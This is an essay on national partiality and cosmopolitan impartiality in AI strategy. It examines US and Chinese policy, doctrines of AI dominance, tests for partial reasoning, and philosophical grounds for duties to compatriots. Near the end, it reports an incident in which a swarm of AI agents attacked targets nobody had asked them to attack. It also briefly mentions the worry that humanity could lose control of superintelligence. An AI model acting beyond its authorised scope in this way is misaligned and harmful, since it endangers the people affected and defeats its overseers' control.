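# National partiality and cosmopolitan impartiality in AI strategy

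## The wish for one's own nation to lead in AI

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), national partiality means giving extra weight to one's own nation or compatriots because they are one's own. Cosmopolitan impartiality means giving equal weight to every person's interests, whatever their nationality. Many citizens, officials and company heads want their own country to build the most capable AI systems and then stay ahead, and the two positions lead to different views of this wish. The governments of the United States and China have both written some version of it into policy. How much the wish matters depends on what advanced AI will be able to do, and experts disagree widely about that.

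### What the leader might gain

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the tasks people now do. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that outperforms the brightest human minds in every domain or, on some definitions, all of humanity combined. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert statements about such systems into three doctrines. Proponents of the dominance doctrine expect the first actor to build ASI to gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Proponents of the extinction doctrine largely agree about ASI's power but expect humanity to lose control of it. Proponents of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the existing economic and military order. Many experts hedge between these views.

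The dominance doctrine rests on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to let its holder dominate all others. Proponents argue that human researchers currently set the pace of AI research, but once AI systems can do most of that research, the pace will depend on how good the systems are, so whoever has the best systems will also improve fastest. The leader would then turn its AI to military research. Amadori and colleagues list the possible advances that proponents mention: missile defences good enough to undo mutually assured destruction (the nuclear stalemate in which each side can destroy the other), cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, huge coordinated drone swarms, and extremely rapid growth in factory output. Finally, the leader would use threats or force to shut down every other AI programme, after which nobody could catch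 up.

The first step requires progress that keeps speeding itself up, not just fast progress. Suppose two countries' systems both double in capability every six months, and one country is six months ahead. The leader is twice as capable as its rival and stays so for as long as the doubling continues. If instead each doubling takes half as long as the one before (six months, then three, then six weeks), the leader improves sixteenfold in a little over eleven months. By then the rival, which started six months later, has not finished its first doubling. For a lead to become insurmountable, this acceleration has to last for a while before shortages of chips or energy slow it down. Proponents reply that AI may ease those shortages too, for instance by designing better chips. That is possible, but it relies on a second conjecture, on top of the one that progress will speed itself up.

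Doubters in the replacement camp expect slower progress and no military technology that lets one actor prevail over all the rest. A rival with nuclear weapons may need only a few surviving warheads to deter an attack, so the leader's new weapons would have to work almost perfectly the first time. Mazarr and Agachi (2025) take a middle position in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, written for RAND, an American policy research organisation. They expect AI to reorder the world's powers as it spreads through thousands of business, government and military tasks, though perhaps later than enthusiasts claim. Such a lead is well worth having, but it looks more like the advantage of industrialising early than a monopoly on the atomic bomb.

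The dominance doctrine also assumes that the people who build ASI will be able to control it. If the extinction camp is right that they won't, the builders' nationality hardly matters. Nobody has yet observed a decisive strategic advantage from AI, and a survey of expert statements can show only what people believe. Some of those people have a stake in the belief. One of the statements that Amadori and colleagues cite for an uncatchable lead comes from an investor pitch by Anthropic, an AI company.

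### The American version

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) has "Winning the Race" on its cover. In the foreword, President Donald Trump calls it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In the introduction, his advisers Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio compare the AI race to the space race and argue that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits.

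*America's AI Action Plan* has three pillars. The first is faster innovation, largely through lighter regulation, and the second is infrastructure (data centres, chip factories and the electricity to run them). The third, diplomacy and security, is the one that mainly concerns other countries. Under it, the White House wants to sell complete packages of American hardware, models and standards to every country willing to join an American alliance, counter Chinese influence in international bodies, and deny adversaries advanced computing chips. It also wants allies to adopt matching export controls, and those that instead sell adversaries what America withholds may face tariffs. In the plan's official online summary, the stated aim is to turn the present American lead into an "enduring global alliance".

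Leading in AI can mean having the most powerful systems or the largest industry. In the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), an order Trump signed the same month, it also means worldwide adoption of American technologies, standards and governance models. These goals differ morally, since a country that sells the most AI does its rivals far less harm than one that can disarm them at will. Mazarr and Agachi, writing four months later, thought the plan set out useful short- and medium-term steps but the country still lacked a comprehensive national strategy.

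Politicians from both major American parties have expressed this wish. In January 2025, days before leaving office, Vice President Kamala Harris also called it imperative that the United States remain the global leader in AI (*Statement by Vice President Harris on the Executive Order*, 2025). But she had a different kind of reason, since she wanted American leadership as a means to AI that serves the public interest. This comes close to a better-values claim, the claim that people of any nationality should prefer a given nation to lead because its values or institutions are better. Trump's advisers also appeal to American values, but most of the benefits they list, such as jobs, security and a higher standard of living, are for Americans.

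The aim has hardly changed since. Within days of taking office, Trump made it policy to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI, in an order reproduced in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. In November 2025, he again described the country as in a race for dominance, in the order that launched a programme of AI for science (reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025)). In September 2026, he told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". In its fact sheet on that change, relayed in Russian in 1news.az's *Белый дом*, the White House still presented the Action Plan's more than 90 federal measures as the way to win.

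Washington still aims to lead in AI, but it has added talks and voluntary checks to its policy. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order of June 2026, Trump conceded that advanced capabilities bring new national security concerns as well as strength. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap as reliance on tech firms* reports that Washington and Beijing agreed that September to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and open a channel for AI incidents. The same month, six American technology companies signed a legally non-binding accord on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), officials and companies set the first deadlines on December 3: an external auditor for each company by the end of 2026, and a board committee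 meeting on compliance by the end of January 2027.

### The Chinese version

In its 2017 *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, China's State Council called AI a new focus of international competition. It aimed for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some parts of the field by 2025, and be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" guidelines of August 2025 emphasised use, with a target of over 90% take-up of AI devices and agents by 2030.

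Beijing's proposals for the rest of the world, by contrast, emphasise equal rights and cooperation. China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* of October 2023 states that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, have an equal right to develop and use AI, and it opposes exclusive blocs that hold others back. In July 2025, days after the American plan appeared, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at a conference in Shanghai. At the same event, China published a *Global AI Governance Action Plan* with the United Nations as a main channel for cooperation.

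China's language is not enough to establish a contrast between American nationalism and Chinese cosmopolitanism. A country that faces foreign controls on its chip supply gains from a rule against exclusive blocs, so a self-interested runner-up would use the same language as a sincere cosmopolitan. China also still has its 2017 target of first place in innovation. Similar caution applies to the phrase "human flourishing", which the White House lists among the goals of American dominance.

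### Partial and impartial reasons

Robert Audi's definition of patriotism, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nationalism*, includes national partiality, which means giving some preference to the needs and interests of one's own country over those of others. If floods strike two countries and leave equal need in both, a donor who gives to the victims at home because they are compatriots shows national partiality. So does an official who wants an AI-designed vaccine to reach her own country's citizens first, without a medical reason for prioritizing them.

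A cosmopolitan donor would send money wherever it relieves the most suffering, and a cosmopolitan adviser on AI policy would count a livelihood lost to automation in Lagos as much as one lost in Ohio. Giving people equal weight does not require helping them all equally, so even a strict impartialist may spend her working life on the people she can reach.

Thomas Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) divided the reasons behind such preferences into "subjective" and "objective" ones. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he adopted Derek Parfit's terms for them, agent-relative and agent-neutral. An agent-relative reason cannot be stated without referring to the person who has it. A father goes to the school play because *his* daughter is in it. An engineer in Shenzhen who wants China to lead in AI because it is *her* country has a reason of the same form. An agent-neutral reason needs no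 such reference. A stranger's toothache is bad, and that gives anyone a reason to help. If an AI system could help terrorists make a pathogen, people everywhere have a reason to want safeguards on it.

Agent-relative reasons can still be general. If the engineer in Shenzhen has a reason to want China to lead, an engineer in Seattle has a matching reason to want the United States to lead, and they cannot both get what they want. The symmetry problem is that a permission to favour one's own nation is equally available to its rivals.

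A special obligation is a duty that someone owes to particular people, but not to people in general, because of a relationship, a role or past dealings with them. Friendship is the usual example, since a friend in trouble has a claim on one's help that a stranger in the same trouble lacks. Similarly, a minister in charge of the power grid owes her own country's population protection from AI-run cyberattacks, but does not owe it to the population next door. Her duty is part of what philosophers call role morality, the duties and permissions that come with an office and may differ from those of a private person. People can also be partial without having an obligation. Someone who badly wants the national team to win the World Cup does not owe the team anything as a result.

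### May, must and how far

Arguments about national leadership often fail to separate whether partiality is permitted, whether it is required, and how far it may go. Suppose an AI researcher has two equally good job offers, one from a laboratory at home and one from a laboratory abroad. May she choose the first because it is at home? Would she wrong her compatriots by choosing the second? If she stays, may she help her laboratory skip safety tests to beat the foreign one? The last question is about racing, which means speeding up AI development mainly to beat a rival.

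Philosophers disagree widely about whether, and how far, people may favour their own country. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Patriotism* (2009), Leo Tolstoy rejected such favouritism because he thought patriotism required people to promote their country's interests at the expense of all others. Alasdair MacIntyre held that patriotism is a central moral virtue, and he accepted that it might sometimes require support for a national enterprise that is not in the best interests of mankind. Machiavelli set no limit, holding that considerations of justice and cruelty should not affect a decision when the country's safety is at stake. The encyclopedia contrasts such unbounded views with "morally bounded" ones, on which people may favour compatriots only in ways that do no significant harm to outsiders, such as breaching their human rights.

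A duty to favor one's own nation would imply that doing so is permitted, but it could be permitted without being a duty. In either case, the question of how far one may go remains open. Parents, for example, must feed their own children but may not take another child's dinner to do it.

Part of the third question is how much partiality to allow. A concern weight measures how much one person's interests count for a decision-maker relative to another's. Suppose an AI policy gives compatriots a benefit of 10 and does foreigners a harm of 25, in the same units. If everyone has a weight of 1, the policy is bad. It is still bad if compatriots have a weight of 2 (20 against 25), but becomes good if they have a weight of 3 (30 against 25). So a person who allows "some" partiality could accept or reject this policy. If she also holds that partiality may not harm outsiders significantly, she may have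 to reject it whatever weight she gives compatriots.

In one sentence of his foreword to the Action Plan, Trump answers two of the three questions. He calls dominance an imperative, meaning that the government must pursue it, and he sets a very ambitious goal by calling for it to be "unquestioned and unchallenged." An American could accept that her government has special obligations to its citizens and still doubt that those obligations extend to dominance over everybody else.

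## Favouring one's own nation versus judging it the better leader

There are three common reasons for wanting one's own nation to lead in AI. Someone may want it because the nation is hers, which is national partiality. She may think her nation would do more good with the lead than its rivals, which is a better-values claim. Or she may think her people would be unsafe if a rival led, which is a security reason. People often fail to distinguish these reasons, which makes it unclear whom they are trying to convince and what evidence would change their minds.

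### Whom each reason should convince

An appeal to national partiality should convince only compatriots. When Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, argues that engineers owe a debt to their nation, he may persuade an American engineer to help America, but he gives a Korean engineer at most a reason to help Korea. Chhabra (2025), testifying to a US Senate committee for Anthropic, said that AI companies have a responsibility to put America's national security first. He presumably meant American companies, since nobody would expect a company in Paris to agree. Chen reports in *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI* that in September 2026 Trump said he wanted to keep the United States ahead of China "because whoever wins AI wins", a reason a Chinese official could also give for keeping China ahead.

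The claim that one's own nation would lead better because of its values should convince anyone who accepts the facts behind it. If independent courts make a government less likely to misuse superintelligence, someone in Nairobi has as much reason to believe that as someone in Chicago. But the claim is harder to defend than a preference for one's own nation, because the speaker has to show that her nation's institutions are better in the respects that matter and would keep working after the nation had gained enormous power.

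A security reason for wanting the lead should convince the people whom the rival would endanger, usually compatriots and allies. Two equally decent governments that fear each other both have such a reason, so the rival need not be worse than one's own country. But safety may not require a lead. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that democracies need enough technology and military strength to deter attacks and defend themselves, and asks what they need to lead in, by how much and for how long. A country that can withstand its rival's drones and cyberattacks may be safe in second place. Someone who wants an overwhelming lead for safety must also argue that even a small lead could grow into a decisive strategic advantage, so that rough equality would not last.

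Some people who argue for national leadership in AI also stand to gain from it. In January 2025, the head of Scale AI ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win the "AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces such appeals back to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting American innovation would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Some advocates sincerely worry about China, and others want government contracts, lighter regulation or returns on their investments. An advocate's hope for profit doesn't refute their argument, but they can't offer it to others as a reason.

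### The switch test and the third-country test

Two thought experiments help a person tell whether she wants her own nation to lead because it is hers or because she judges it the better leader. In the switch test, she imagines that the rival has the better institutions, by her own standards, and asks whether she would then want it to lead. In the third-country test, she asks whether a Brazilian or an Indian who knew the same facts should share her preference.

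Laura, an American nurse, might hope that an American company will build superintelligence before a Chinese one does because she thinks American courts and newspapers would expose a government that abused it. To apply the switch test, she imagines that by 2035 China's courts and newspapers have become free and America's have lost their freedom. If she now hopes that China gets there first, courts and newspapers were her reason. If she still prefers America, she has some other reason. She might say that even a well-governed China could turn its weapons on Americans. She can test that reason by also imagining that inspectors trusted by both sides have made such an attack impossible. If she prefers America even then, her preference is partiality. Perhaps she wants her country to be first, or wants the new jobs and medicines to reach Americans before anyone else.

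For the third-country test, Laura puts her case to Rohan, a teacher in Pune. He believes everything she says about American courts and newspapers, but he doesn't vote in American elections, and American courts mostly protect people in America. He needs to know how each country would treat Indians if it had the lead, including whether it would share its medicines, dictate the terms of trade or threaten force. If America would treat outsiders better, he should share Laura's preference. If the two would treat them equally badly, her facts, though true, give him little reason to take her side, because her claim was really about what is better for people who live under American institutions.

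Rohan may also prefer that neither country lead. Writing from New Delhi, Kumari (2026) asks in *AI slow down* whether the rest of the world can have a say if the two powers set the pace. An Indian could accept that one of them would lead better and still want a rough balance between them, because that would leave India some room to bargain.

| Reason for wanting one's nation to lead | Would she switch if the rival had better institutions? | Should a Brazilian or an Indian agree? |
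|---|---|---|
| It is ours | No | No, though they may favour their own countries |
| It would lead better | Yes | Yes, if "better" covers the treatment of outsiders |
| We would be unsafe if a rival led | Only if better institutions made the rival less dangerous to us | Only if the rival endangers them too |

A speaker can try to give a security reason wider appeal by pointing out that an attack on Americans would be terrible regardless of their nationality. Rohan can agree, but an American attack on Chinese people would be terrible too, so he has to compare the two dangers, which requires a view about how each government would behave. A security argument addressed to the whole world is therefore very close to a claim that one side has better values.

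Most people are somewhat partial and also care how the leader would use its power, so their answer to the switch test will depend on how much better the rival is. Suppose a lead by the home country would bring compatriots and foreigners 10 units of benefit each, while a lead by the rival would bring compatriots 6 and foreigners 18. Someone who weighs both groups equally wants the rival to lead (24 against 20). Someone who gives compatriots twice the weight is indifferent (30 against 30), and someone who gives them three times the weight wants her own country to lead (40 against 36). All of them can agree that the rival would do more good overall. So a partial person can favour her own country without any false beliefs about it, as long as she admits that she is partial.

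Neither test can establish that a belief is true. Laura could be right that America would lead better even if she would have believed it anyway. Failing the switch test would show only that she is partial, which may be permissible. People are also poor judges of what they would want in imaginary situations. The third-country test is harder to cheat on because one can ask actual Brazilians and Indians.

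### Aschenbrenner and Amodei

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay predicting that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and calling for a government-led American project to build it. He argued on security grounds that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. He also claimed that America had better values, writing that "the torch of liberty will not survive Xi getting AGI first". And he wanted American AI laboratories to put the national interest first, a demand that applies only to Americans.

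The appeal to liberty does fairly well on both tests. Indians have as much use for liberty as Americans do, and if China became free while America became a dictatorship, the same argument would favour China. But it supports a lead by *some* free country. To support an American lead in particular, it needs the further premise that no other free country is able to lead, which a person can believe without being partial. The demand about the national interest is harder to reconcile with this appeal, because American interests and other people's liberty can conflict, as when a friendly dictator wants to buy surveillance software.

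In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published that October, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei hoped that a coalition of democracies would lead in AI. He wanted this "entente" to secure its supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips. Its aims were to keep authoritarian states from overpowering democracies and to prevent human rights abuses under authoritarian rule. The first aim gives people in democracies a security reason to support the coalition, while the second gives anyone a reason, above all the people who suffer the abuses. Because membership depends on being a democracy, the proposal passes the switch test on paper. An America that became a dictatorship would have no claim to lead, and a democratic China could join.

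The third-country test is harder for the coalition proposal to pass. The coalition would offer the benefits of powerful AI to more and more countries in exchange for their support, and use its military superiority to put pressure on them. A Brazilian government might well accept for the benefits or under that pressure, without believing that the coalition would lead better. Earlier in the same essay, Amodei called it "a terrible moral failure" if AI enriched the developed world and did little for the rest, and he wrote of a dignity and equality that "we owe to every human being on earth". It is odd to demand support in exchange for something one already owes. He could reply that the coalition should give medicine to everyone and bargain only with the other benefits, though it would then have less to offer.

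By January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, Amodei wanted democracies to use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He entirely ruled out mass surveillance and mass propaganda against a government's own population. This strengthens his claim that democracies have better values, because he named in advance some of the conduct that would undermine it. But these absolute limits protect a democracy's own citizens, and he considered the same tools legitimate against autocratic adversaries. An outsider would want to know how the limits apply to people who are neither citizens nor adversaries.

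An outsider would also look at how democracies behave abroad. The American magazine Current Affairs criticises Amodei's picture of good democracies restraining bad autocracies, citing what it describes as a recent American invasion of one country and an attempt to starve another into submission. A defender of American leadership could dispute that account, or argue that a rival would do worse. Either reply would address how America treats people in other countries, which is the relevant question for Rohan, while a defence of American elections would not.

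In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He wanted companies in democratic countries to coordinate first and democratic governments then to attempt coordination with authoritarian ones, though not strictly in that order. He expected developers could do this without giving up their commercial advantage or "the United States' lead in AI". In a passage that Bauschard quotes, he also warned that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world. He wrote that Chinese projects would run risks that American companies are carefully preventing and, if they escaped those risks, could dominate democracies militarily.

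So Amodei moves between protecting democracy, the United States, the world and the companies' business, and what serves one of these aims may not serve the others. If the aim is to protect democracy, a lead that America shared with Europe, Japan and India would do as well as an American one. If it is to keep Americans safe, a Brazilian reader still needs a reason to think a Chinese lead would endanger Brazil more than an American one would. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote, in an essay that Transformer quotes, that the greatest risk of AI is that China dominates the world and "we — the United States and the West — do not". His statement raises the same question, since that "we" may not include Brazilians.

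The size of the lead raises a similar problem. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei insisted a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and that he backed limits on China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Security concerns could justify both positions. But TVN24's *Chiny wbrew trendowi. "Sianie strachu"*, a Polish news report, says he wants democracies to have the largest possible lead over autocracies, and Anthropic hoped for a lead of 12 to 24 months in a 2026 policy paper. People who want a lead that large need to explain why a smaller one would be unsafe, or else rely on the claim that their side has better values.

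Some critics reject this strategy on grounds that even an American who strongly favours her own country could accept. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that the entente strategy is flawed whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences, and that it is against America's security interests. The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise argue that racing is against the interests of the nations involved.

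China's state-backed *Global Times* dismissed Amodei's September essay as a "Cold War playbook" for preserving American hegemony, according to Chen. Its editorial writers treated his claim about better values as disguised partiality. One can test their sincerity the same way, by asking whether they would object to a Chinese plan to keep America behind. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, gave a reason that does not depend on nationality. In a blog post translated in Zhang's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026), he feared a future in which a few technology companies control the best AI, and he wanted everyone to have open, cheap access to it. He did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide that. If he is consistent, he should object just as much to a Chinese company that kept the best AI to itself. His view also suits his employer, which gives its models away, much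 as Amodei's view suits an American company with Chinese competitors.

### "AI nationalism" in the US Senate

American politicians and company witnesses mixed the same reasons when they discussed how to regulate AI. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied 15 hours of testimony from six Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. She sorted passages of testimony into themes and repeatedly found the beliefs that AI has tremendous potential benefits and that its development is inevitable, as well as a cluster of ideas she calls AI nationalism.

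She defines AI nationalism as the belief that American companies are doing necessary work by building technologies that promote the country's "culture, values, and interests". Both this definition and her examples cover more than one reason for wanting America to lead. Senator Chris Coons worried that China was building AI to reinforce the Communist Party's core values, and he wanted AI that strengthens open markets, open societies and democracy. This is mostly a claim about which country has better values. An Indian democrat could accept most of it, though she might hesitate over open markets, where American companies do well.

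William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia spoke of balancing national security and the misuse of AI against preserving the American lead. Since he weighs the lead against security, he can't be treating it here as a means to security. His reason for valuing it could be partiality towards America, an unstated claim that American values are better, or the commercial interest of a company that sells chips abroad.

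Rijul Gupta, head of the company DeepMedia, urged the senators not to copy Chinese regulation. He cited a legal scholar's distinction between a state-driven Chinese approach, a rights-driven European one and a market-driven American one, and warned that the state-driven approach seriously harms the public. If he is right, people everywhere have a reason to avoid it. But the harm he describes is not a reason to choose the American approach over the European one, which a Brazilian might well prefer. Senator Amy Klobuchar recommended the "American way of putting things in place", but calling an approach American does not give a foreigner a reason to want it.

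Leach argues that this way of talking shuts out criticism, because critics of the AI industry can seem to be criticising American values. Her quotations make that plausible. She chose them as representative but does not report how often each theme came up, so her study is good evidence that speakers mixed these reasons but weak evidence of how common it was. She is also openly critical of the industry, and another reader might attribute more of the testimony to ordinary worry about Chinese military power.

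### Keller's bad-faith argument

The switch test works only if people can tell what moves them. The philosopher Simon Keller argued in *Patriotism as Bad Faith* (2005) that patriots often can't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he starts by contrasting patriotism with friendship. A person can love a friend while having a low opinion of her qualities, but a patriot thinks well of her country and explains her loyalty by citing its virtues and achievements. She also has to believe that she formed this opinion by judging the country's record fairly.

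A patriot is loyal to her country because it is hers, not because of the virtues she sees in it. She would not transfer her loyalty to a neighbouring country that had the same virtues to a higher degree. Her loyalty gives her a motive to think well of her country whether or not the evidence supports her, so she comes to judge it differently from other countries. An American patriot may take it as typical of China when she reads that a Chinese company skipped its safety tests, but blame one careless executive when she reads the same about an American company.

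She also can't admit where her beliefs come from without giving up the belief that her good opinion is fair, so she hides their source from herself. This is what Keller means by bad faith. He concludes that there is a presumptive case for counting patriotism as a vice.

One reply is that a patriot needs no list of virtues, because she can care about her country simply as her own country and home. The encyclopedia grants that this is patriotism, though not a very admirable kind, and quotes J. G. Zimmermann's comparison to "the love of an ass for its stall". Keller may have accepted the point in later work without changing his view of how good such loyalty is. A second reply is that most reasonably stable countries that let people flourish and can face some of their own failings deserve conditional allegiance despite their flaws.

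Other philosophers reply that a patriot may be loyal to what her country could become. Alasdair MacIntyre thought of the nation as a project, and Richard Rorty saw it as a story still in progress. Such a patriot can admit her country's bad record as long as she has grounds to think it can improve and that she can help. Keller answers that patriots can deceive themselves about their country's future as easily as about its past. That seems right, but it shows only that a hopeful patriot may be deceiving herself, and the original argument claimed more.

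These replies may well defend patriotism against Keller's criticism, but they give much less support to better-values claims about AI. Someone who loves her country simply because it is home is not making a claim about how it would use superintelligence. The defender of conditional allegiance says that her country is good enough, but a better-values claim requires it to be better than its rival. Hopes for what a country may become are a poor guide to how it would behave if it gained the lead in five years. To argue that her nation should lead because it would lead better, a patriot has to go back to comparing nations' records, and Keller expects her to be biased in that comparison.

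Tolstoy complained that patriots all think their own country is the best, when only one can be. The encyclopedia's answer is that a patriot need not rank her country above all others. But someone who claims her country has better values than its rivals does rank it above them, so Tolstoy's complaint applies to her. If Americans and Chinese both make this claim by the same standard, at least one side is wrong.

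If most people praise their own country whatever its record, an outsider learns little from the praise. Suppose that 90 out of 100 citizens of a country that would lead better say that it would, and that 80 out of 100 citizens of a country that would lead worse make the same claim about theirs. An outsider thinks a given country is equally likely to be the better or the worse leader, and then a randomly chosen citizen tells her it is the better one. Her confidence that it is better should rise only from 50% to about 53% (90 divided by 170). If only 30 out of 100 citizens of the worse country made the claim, it should rise to 75%. These numbers are invented, and Keller's argument is about the nature of loyalty and does not measure how strong the bias is.

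She can learn more from evidence she can check herself, such as court rulings against a government or published reports of failed safety tests. Amodei, for example, has claimed that American companies are carefully preventing risks that Chinese projects would run. In the same essay, he described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, and said that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. These incidents don't contradict his claim, since careful companies can have accidents, but to support the comparison we would need to examine the safety record of Chinese developers by the same standard. Bauschard complains that the case against a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated". The head of an American AI company also has business reasons to think well of American AI companies, so patriotism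 may have nothing to do with Amodei's claim.

A patriot who worries that Keller is right about her can choose her standards before she looks at either country's record, and write down what would change her mind. She can also ask people from third countries to judge, though a Pole and a Pakistani may disagree about America and China more because of their countries' alliances than because of the evidence.

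## What might ground special duties to compatriots

A person who wants her nation to lead in AI because it is hers has to defend that loyalty itself, which she can't do by praising her country. In *Is Patriotism a Virtue?*, MacIntyre (1984) gives the example of two sociologists in the First World War, Max Weber, who supported Germany as the champion of culture, and Émile Durkheim, who supported France as the champion of civilisation. MacIntyre doesn't count this as patriotism, because foreigners could share their reasons.

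Between 1984 and 2007, philosophers proposed at least seven grounds for special duties to compatriots. They did not have AI in mind, so one has to infer what each ground implies for AI policy.

### Between family and race

Most people approve of partiality towards one's own children and condemn partiality towards one's own race. In *The justification of national partiality*, Hurka (1997) asks whether national partiality is more like the first or the second. Paul Gomberg had already given the harsher answer in a 1990 article titled "Patriotism Is Like Racism".

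If a government offered free retraining only to white workers who lost their jobs to AI, nearly everyone would call it racist, but few would object if it limited the offer to citizens. Anyone who defends the citizens-only policy and rejects the whites-only one has to name a relevant difference between them. Choice can't be that difference, since most people choose their nationality no more than their race. Saying "these are my compatriots" isn't enough either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if the word "my" could show by itself that an attitude is morally valuable, it would do the same for tribalism, racism and sexism.

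McMahan, in *The Limits of National Partiality*, places nationality between family and race, and thinks each kind of relationship needs its own assessment. He considers three ways of justifying partiality. One appeals to the personal point of view: people naturally care more about some people than others, and morality should leave room for that. He doubts this can justify national partiality, because a mother has duties to her son even if she doesn't care about him, and racists also care more about their own group.

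Another justification for partiality is that it has good effects. Love is necessary for a good life, and nobody can love everyone equally, so morality has to permit the partiality that comes with love. National feeling also has benefits, such as security, self-esteem and a willingness to make sacrifices for strangers. But McMahan argues that people could get most of these benefits from a mixture of attachments, to a profession, a region or a political cause as well as a nation, and that they would then feel less hostility towards outsiders. He admits he hasn't shown that most people can live this way.

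The remaining possibility is that the relationship itself creates reasons, as parenthood seems to. An obvious source of these reasons is what compatriots have in common, but similarity sways people so easily that their feelings don't prove much about their duties. In experiments that McMahan describes, people who were told that they belonged to a group who overestimate the number of dots on a screen favoured others in that group, even when they didn't really belong to it.

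National character is a weak basis for special duties to compatriots, because some compatriots lack the supposed virtues and many foreigners have them. Racists who claim to value the character behind skin colour face the same problem, though a shared upbringing makes character match nationality somewhat better than it matches race. That upbringing also teaches people to admire the character it gives them, so their admiration is poor evidence that it is admirable. If it is admirable, foreigners have just as much reason to favour the people who have it, which makes the reason agent-neutral. Even a good value that all compatriots and nobody else shared would at most permit them to favour one another, not require it. McMahan gives the example of two philosophers who both love rational argument. Either could stop sharing that value by taking up mysticism, but neither could escape a real special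 obligation that way.

Shared values are a problematic basis for national partiality in AI, because people in other countries can hold them too. A programmer in Bangalore may believe in free speech and open markets more firmly than many Americans do. If those values are the reason to favour people, an American company has reason to favour her over some Americans.

McMahan makes an exception for victims of discrimination, who he thinks may favour one another because they suffer the same injustice, whatever else they have in common. Bascara (2015), in *Compatriot partiality and cosmopolitan justice*, extends this kind of defence to nations, treating partiality as a temporary way for oppressed people to free themselves. This defence could support a formerly colonised country that reserves its few computing centres for its own researchers, but it gives little support to partiality by the United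 States or China, which are already far ahead of nearly everyone in AI.

Gomberg's comparison of patriotism to racism is a strong objection to partiality based on shared traits. It is weaker if compatriots have done something for one another or live under the same state's power, since people of the same race need not have either relationship.

### A morality learned in a community

MacIntyre argues for patriotism from three premises. The first is that people can only learn moral rules in the version that some particular community practises. Many societies tell children to honour their parents, for example, but differ about what honouring them involves and even about who counts as a father or mother. The second is that moral rules are justified by the goods they make possible, and people only enjoy those goods in the life of a particular community. The third is that people remain moral because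 those around them expect it of them and help them when they are weak. Someone cut off from her community would therefore probably lose her grip on morality altogether. If so, her loyalty to it can't be opposed to morality, since she needs that loyalty to be moral.

The encyclopedia presents this as his own view, but in the lecture he declines to choose between patriotism and its liberal critics. He says that the choice depends entirely on whether the three premises are true, and that his argument doesn't settle whether they are.

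Stephen Nathanson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, grants all three premises but objects that the group people owe loyalty to for teaching them morality could be a family, a town or a religion. A defender of patriotism can reply with another of MacIntyre's ideas, that each person's life is part of a longer story. A German born in 1990 can't work out what she owes to the descendants of her country's victims without knowing German history. That seems right, but her family, her church and Europe have histories too, and the reply doesn't show that her nation's history should come first.

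MacIntyre also concedes to critics that patriotism is "a permanent source of moral danger". A patriot may oppose her government, but she can't question everything about the nation as a continuing project. He discusses Adam von Trott, who stayed in Germany to replace Hitler from within because he wanted to save the country founded in 1871. To do this, von Trott had to appear to serve the Nazi state, and so he strengthened it. MacIntyre thinks liberal morality is dangerous too, because every country needs soldiers who will risk their lives without first judging each war impartially.

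An AI researcher may have learned much of her professional morality from colleagues in a dozen countries, through the papers they share and the mistakes they criticise. On these premises, she owes some loyalty to that international community. For most people, the argument supports protecting the schools, workplaces and local institutions that keep them moral. A foreign power with superintelligence could destroy these, but so could a domestic company that replaced teachers and neighbours with chatbots.

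None of this is a reason to dominate other communities. But MacIntyre thinks patriotism requires a willingness to go to war when the community's survival is at stake, and perhaps when only its "large interests" are. His example is two communities that need the same scarce land or fuel. Someone who believes that advanced chips are equally vital and scarce could use this ground to defend a ruthless race for them. It is probably the most useful of the seven grounds to an advocate of racing, though MacIntyre himself warns about where it leads.

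### The value of belonging to a nation

Miller (2005) argues in *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots* that a relationship creates special duties if it is valuable in itself, the duties are integral to it, and it is not founded on injustice. A street gang fails the last condition, however much its members enjoy belonging. Miller thinks nations can meet all three. In a passage quoted by Brighouse and Swift in *Legitimate partiality, parents and patriots*, he argues that people who dismiss their national identity lose the chance to see their lives as part of "a collective project that has been handed down from generation to generation". He also thinks a shared identity makes people more willing to support fair redistribution and democratic decisions.

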